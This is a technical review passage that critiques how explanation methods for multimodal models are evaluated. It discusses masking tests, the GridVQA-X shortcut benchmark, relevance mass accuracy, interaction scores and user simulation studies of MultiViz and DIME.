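*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves that even for a linear model, the best attribution method depends on how the test changes the input. Suppose one pixel has a value of 0.1 and a weight of 3, and another has a value of 2 and a weight of 1. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 2 respectively, so the second pixel matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Each ranking is correct for its own kind of change, so methods that multiply the weight by the value do best when pixels are set to zero, and methods that use only the weight do best when noise is added.

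Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier. In the deletion test, the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted parts of the image. The ranking was more stable in the insertion test, which starts from an empty image and adds the most important parts first, but 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data. Every existing replacement they tried either left some of the information in the image or produced strange images.

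The same concern applies to tests of interactions. FIxLIP did well on an insertion/deletion test that used FIxLIP's own masking rule to remove parts of the input, and the test of FL-I2MoE likewise masked the pairs that FL-I2MoE had scored. Such tests can show how well an explanation predicts the model's response to one kind of removal, which is useful if that removal could really happen, as when a sensor fails. Testing with a removal rule that none of the methods uses would make the comparison fairer, though the rule could still favour one of them by accident.

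### Phrases that refer to a known object

Artificial scenes allow attributions to be tested without masking. Liang and colleagues tested MultiViz's second derivatives on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated shapes with known positions. They chose 52 phrases that each referred to one object, and checked whether that object's box had the highest average derivative.

For MDETR, which answered 99.5% of CLEVR questions correctly, the explanation ranked the right object first for 55.8% of phrases and in the top two for 80.7%. For an older model with 68.5% accuracy, the figures were 21.2% and 32.7%. The researchers assume that a model as accurate as MDETR must match phrases to the right objects. This is plausible, but it doesn't apply to the older model, where either the model or the explanation could be responsible for a wrong object.

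The results were worse on real photographs, where the method found the right objects 44% of the time for ViLT and 35% for CLIP. Random matching would find them 34% of the time.

Liang and colleagues also say that MultiViz passes the model randomisation test, but they compared two trained models instead of randomising the weights of one.

### How GridVQA-X works

The benchmark GridVQA-X, which Belsare and colleagues released in June 2026, is meant to control the model's reasoning as well as the data. Each input is a grid of coloured shapes with a question such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares left of the circle are the targets, and the circle is an anchor. Questions have up to three anchors, and some ask whether a matching object exists rather than how many do. The grids are sparse or dense.

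There are two versions of the dataset:

- In the pure version, some red squares are in the wrong place. If a question has several anchors, the generator tries to add squares that meet every condition except one, so ignoring any anchor leads to mistakes.
- In the shortcut version, every red square is in the right place. Counting all the red squares always gives the correct answer, so a model can ignore the word "left" and the blue circle.

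On the pure version, counting every object that matches the target's description works only 36% of the time.

Belsare and colleagues trained one MDETR model on each version. The shortcut model scored 100% on its own data but 49% on the pure data. It still correctly answered all the pure questions that asked only whether one kind of object was present or how many there were, such as "Is there any red circle?". But on sparse grids, it got only 8% of counting questions right when they had two anchors and specified both colour and shape. The model trained on pure data scored 100% in nearly every category of pure question. These results are good evidence that the two models work differently. Comparing the shortcut model's wrong answers with the total number of red squares would test directly whether it used the intended shortcut.

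### What the explanation methods scored

To score a heatmap, Belsare and colleagues draw a mask around the targets and anchors. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total absolute value that falls inside the mask:

RMA = Σ_mask |I(x, y)| / Σ_image |I(x, y)|

where I(x, y) is the heatmap's value at a pixel. These are the averages, with DIME's calculated from the published rows for sparse grids:

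| | Reasoning model | Shortcut model |
|---|---|---|
| MultiSHAP | 0.616 | 0.689 |
| MultiViz | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DIME | 0.25 | 0.23 |

They also thresholded each heatmap and measured its overlap with the mask as a share of the combined area. The overlap was below 0.10 for MultiViz on almost every kind of question, about 0.20 for DIME, and often above 0.50 for MultiSHAP. MultiViz's low result is consistent with its better result on CLEVR, because the CLEVR test averaged the values within each object's box and so ignored scattered pixels outside the boxes. Such pixels greatly reduce the overlap with a mask.

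EMAP and InterSHAP give interaction scores instead of heatmaps. The reasoning model's interaction score fell from 0.821 to 0.673 with EMAP, and from 0.921 to 0.629 with InterSHAP, when counting questions that specified both colour and shape had three anchors instead of one. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to interactions.

Belsare and colleagues conclude that MultiViz cannot detect the difference between the models, that MultiSHAP favours the shortcut, and that EMAP "hallucinates" synergy, but their results support a narrower conclusion.

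### Why a high score for the shortcut model may be correct

The published breakdown tests each model on its own dataset, so the scenes change along with the model. A heatmap that marks every red square equally and nothing else would have an RMA of 3/6 = 50% in a pure scene with three targets and three misplaced red squares. The same heatmap would score 100% in a shortcut scene with three targets, because there are no other red squares to highlight.

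That heatmap would even be the right explanation for the shortcut model, because the model ignores the blue circle. RMA doesn't penalise a heatmap for leaving out the anchor, although the anchor distinguishes the two kinds of reasoning. MultiSHAP's higher score for the shortcut model therefore isn't evidence that its explanation is wrong.

MultiViz's averages were equal for the reasoning model and the shortcut model, but the method did not give the same results for both. On sparse grids, its RMA for one group of counting questions was 0.513 for the reasoning model and 0.376 for the shortcut model. For one group of existence questions, it was 0.378 for the reasoning model and 0.518 for the shortcut model. These differences may come from the scenes.

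RMA also depends on the size of the mask, as Belsare and colleagues acknowledge. A uniform heatmap has an RMA equal to the mask's share of the image. When grids became denser, DIME's RMA on counting questions without anchors rose from 0.267 to 0.414, while its overlap with the mask fell slightly.

Their definition of the right explanation is also questionable. They argue that no change to an object outside the mask can affect the correct answer. Removing a misplaced red square leaves the answer unchanged, but moving it to the left of the circle adds one to the count, so a model that reasons correctly has to check the position of every red square. MultiSHAP also masks the anchor in many of its contexts, and then the model can't tell which red squares count. Some relevance on misplaced squares is therefore expected, even for the reasoning model.

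### One heatmap discards the pairs

RMA needs one value per pixel, but MultiSHAP produces a score for every patch and word. Wang and Wang offer both a separate heatmap for each word and a single map averaged over all the words. The single map can be identical for two models that work differently, as in this invented example:

| | "red" | "left" | "blue" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model: red square | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
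| Reasoning model: blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shortcut model: red square | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shortcut model: blue circle | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The totals match, but only the reasoning model has interactions with "left". So a low score for the combined heatmap doesn't show that the original pair scores missed this difference. The pair scores couldn't show a joint effect of "left", the square and the circle, but they might be enough to distinguish these two models.

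### Matching words to objects is an interaction

Belsare and colleagues describe the shortcut as cross-modal in some places and unimodal in another. It is an interaction by Hessel and Lee's definition, for the same reason as in the earlier example of dog and cat captions. Whether a picture with three red squares and one blue circle supports the answer "3" depends on which shape the question asks about, and no sum of a picture score and a question score can reproduce that. EMAP's 60% may therefore be correct, even though a single interaction score can't show whether a model matches words to objects or works out positions.

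The paper also misdescribes EMAP, which pairs each text with every image and averages the logits. It says that EMAP searches for the smallest change that alters a prediction, and it explains the 60% by saying that masking either modality weakens the shortcut. That explanation is wrong, because EMAP doesn't mask either modality. The appendix describes EMAP correctly, so the experiment may still have used the right method.

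### More steps need not mean a higher score

The benchmark requires interaction scores to rise with the number of anchors in the reasoning model and to stay the same in the shortcut model. The definitions of EMAP and InterSHAP don't imply this, because both methods measure how far an output depends on the combination of image and text, not how many steps the combination takes. If the output for a one-anchor question already depends entirely on the combination, its interaction share is 100%, and adding anchors can't raise it.

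The share can also fall for a good reason. More conditions usually leave fewer matching objects, so a long question makes a low count more likely before the model has looked at the picture. Belsare and colleagues report that "1" is the most common answer to one group of three-anchor questions on sparse grids, at 37.2%. Suppose the probability of the correct answer "1" is as follows:

| | One anchor | Three anchors |
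|---|---|---|
| v(nothing) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| v(image) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| v(text) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Interaction's share | 100% | 75% |

The model answers perfectly in both columns, but the share falls because the longer question is more informative on its own. A decline in the share therefore doesn't prove that a method has failed, though the published decline may have a different cause.

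### What paired models can establish

The design of GridVQA-X is still better than checking heatmaps against human expectations. Its results show that a user could not reliably tell from the published scores and combined heatmaps which of the two models they had. Explaining both models on the same pure scenes and comparing their pair scores for "left" would test whether the methods themselves can distinguish the models. Belsare and colleagues run the shortcut model on pure scenes as one of their settings, and future work should develop that comparison.

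Both models were trained, so exactly what they learned is still somewhat uncertain. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this by pairing artificial data with handcrafted models whose rules the researchers know. A method that fails there is definitely wrong about that model, but success is weaker evidence because a large network may behave quite differently. Belsare and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their flat grids, which lack the noise of real images and cover only positions and simple attributes.

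### Can people predict the model's answers?

User studies test whether explanations are useful, not whether they are faithful. In a simulation test, people predict what the model will answer, including when it is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird classifiers, distinguishes predicting the model's answer from identifying the bird, since a participant may identify the bird correctly but fail to predict the model's mistake.

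Liang and colleagues ran a simulation test of MultiViz with 15 people who had a background in science or engineering and knew the basics of machine learning. There were five groups of three, and each person predicted 20 answers per dataset. Each group saw everything the previous one did, plus one more kind of explanation:

| Added explanation | Questions about photographs | Film genres | Sentiment |
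|---|---|---|---|
| Importance within each modality | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Cross-modal interactions | 65.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Input parts behind the model's internal features | 61.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| Other inputs that activate the same features | 71.7% | 61.7% | 100% |
| Weights of the features in the prediction | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100% |

On the photographs, adding interactions raised the average score by two questions out of 20, and the later additions helped more. Three other people who saw only the similar inputs and the feature weights scored 71.7%, higher than the group that saw importance and interactions. The study suggests that the complete set of explanations helps people predict a model's behavior, but it provides little evidence about interactions on their own.

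No group made predictions without explanations. Participants could have answered the questions themselves and matched the model whenever both were right, so we can't tell how much of the 55% came from the explanations. This matters because *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) found that existing explanations did not help people predict a question-answering model, although practice with the model did. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a better design for language models, in which people make predictions before and after seeing the explanations. The same design could compare separate heatmaps with heatmaps that include interactions.

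### Confidence, agreement and finding faults

The studies in which people diagnose a model's reasoning measured something weaker. With DIME, five people became more confident and agreed more about whether LXMERT had relied on the image, the question or both, but nobody knew the right answers. In a second DIME study, people could categorise 118 of 140 cases by whether LXMERT had found the parts of the image it needed, but there was no comparison group. The published counts for the three categories (69, 35 and 34) add up to 138, not 118, so Lyu and colleagues' conclusion that the model found all the necessary parts about half the time is uncertain.

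MultiViz reports a similar study with a control group. Ten people sorted 23 of LXMERT's mistakes into failures to recognise something in one modality, failures to connect the modalities, and failures in the final prediction. The five who saw MultiViz had an average confidence of 4.21 out of 5, compared with 2.15 for the five who saw only the input and the answers. They also agreed with each other more (0.60, compared with 0.14). But a misleading explanation could also make people confidently agree on the wrong cause.

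The best practical evidence comes from a small debugging case. Three people used MultiViz to examine the internal features most active when LXMERT made mistakes, and found that two of the top five concerned colour. The model was right on only 5.5% of the cases where either the correct answer or its own answer was blue. The interaction maps often looked correct in these cases, which suggested that the problem was elsewhere. The researchers searched the code and found that a widely used version of LXMERT's image encoder swapped the red and blue channels of each picture.

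A bug in the code can be checked independently, unlike a confidence rating. But one success without a comparison group doesn't show that people find faults faster with MultiViz, since the low accuracy on blue might have led them to the same bug without it. A stronger study would plant known faults in several models, give explanations to only some participants, and count the faults each group found.
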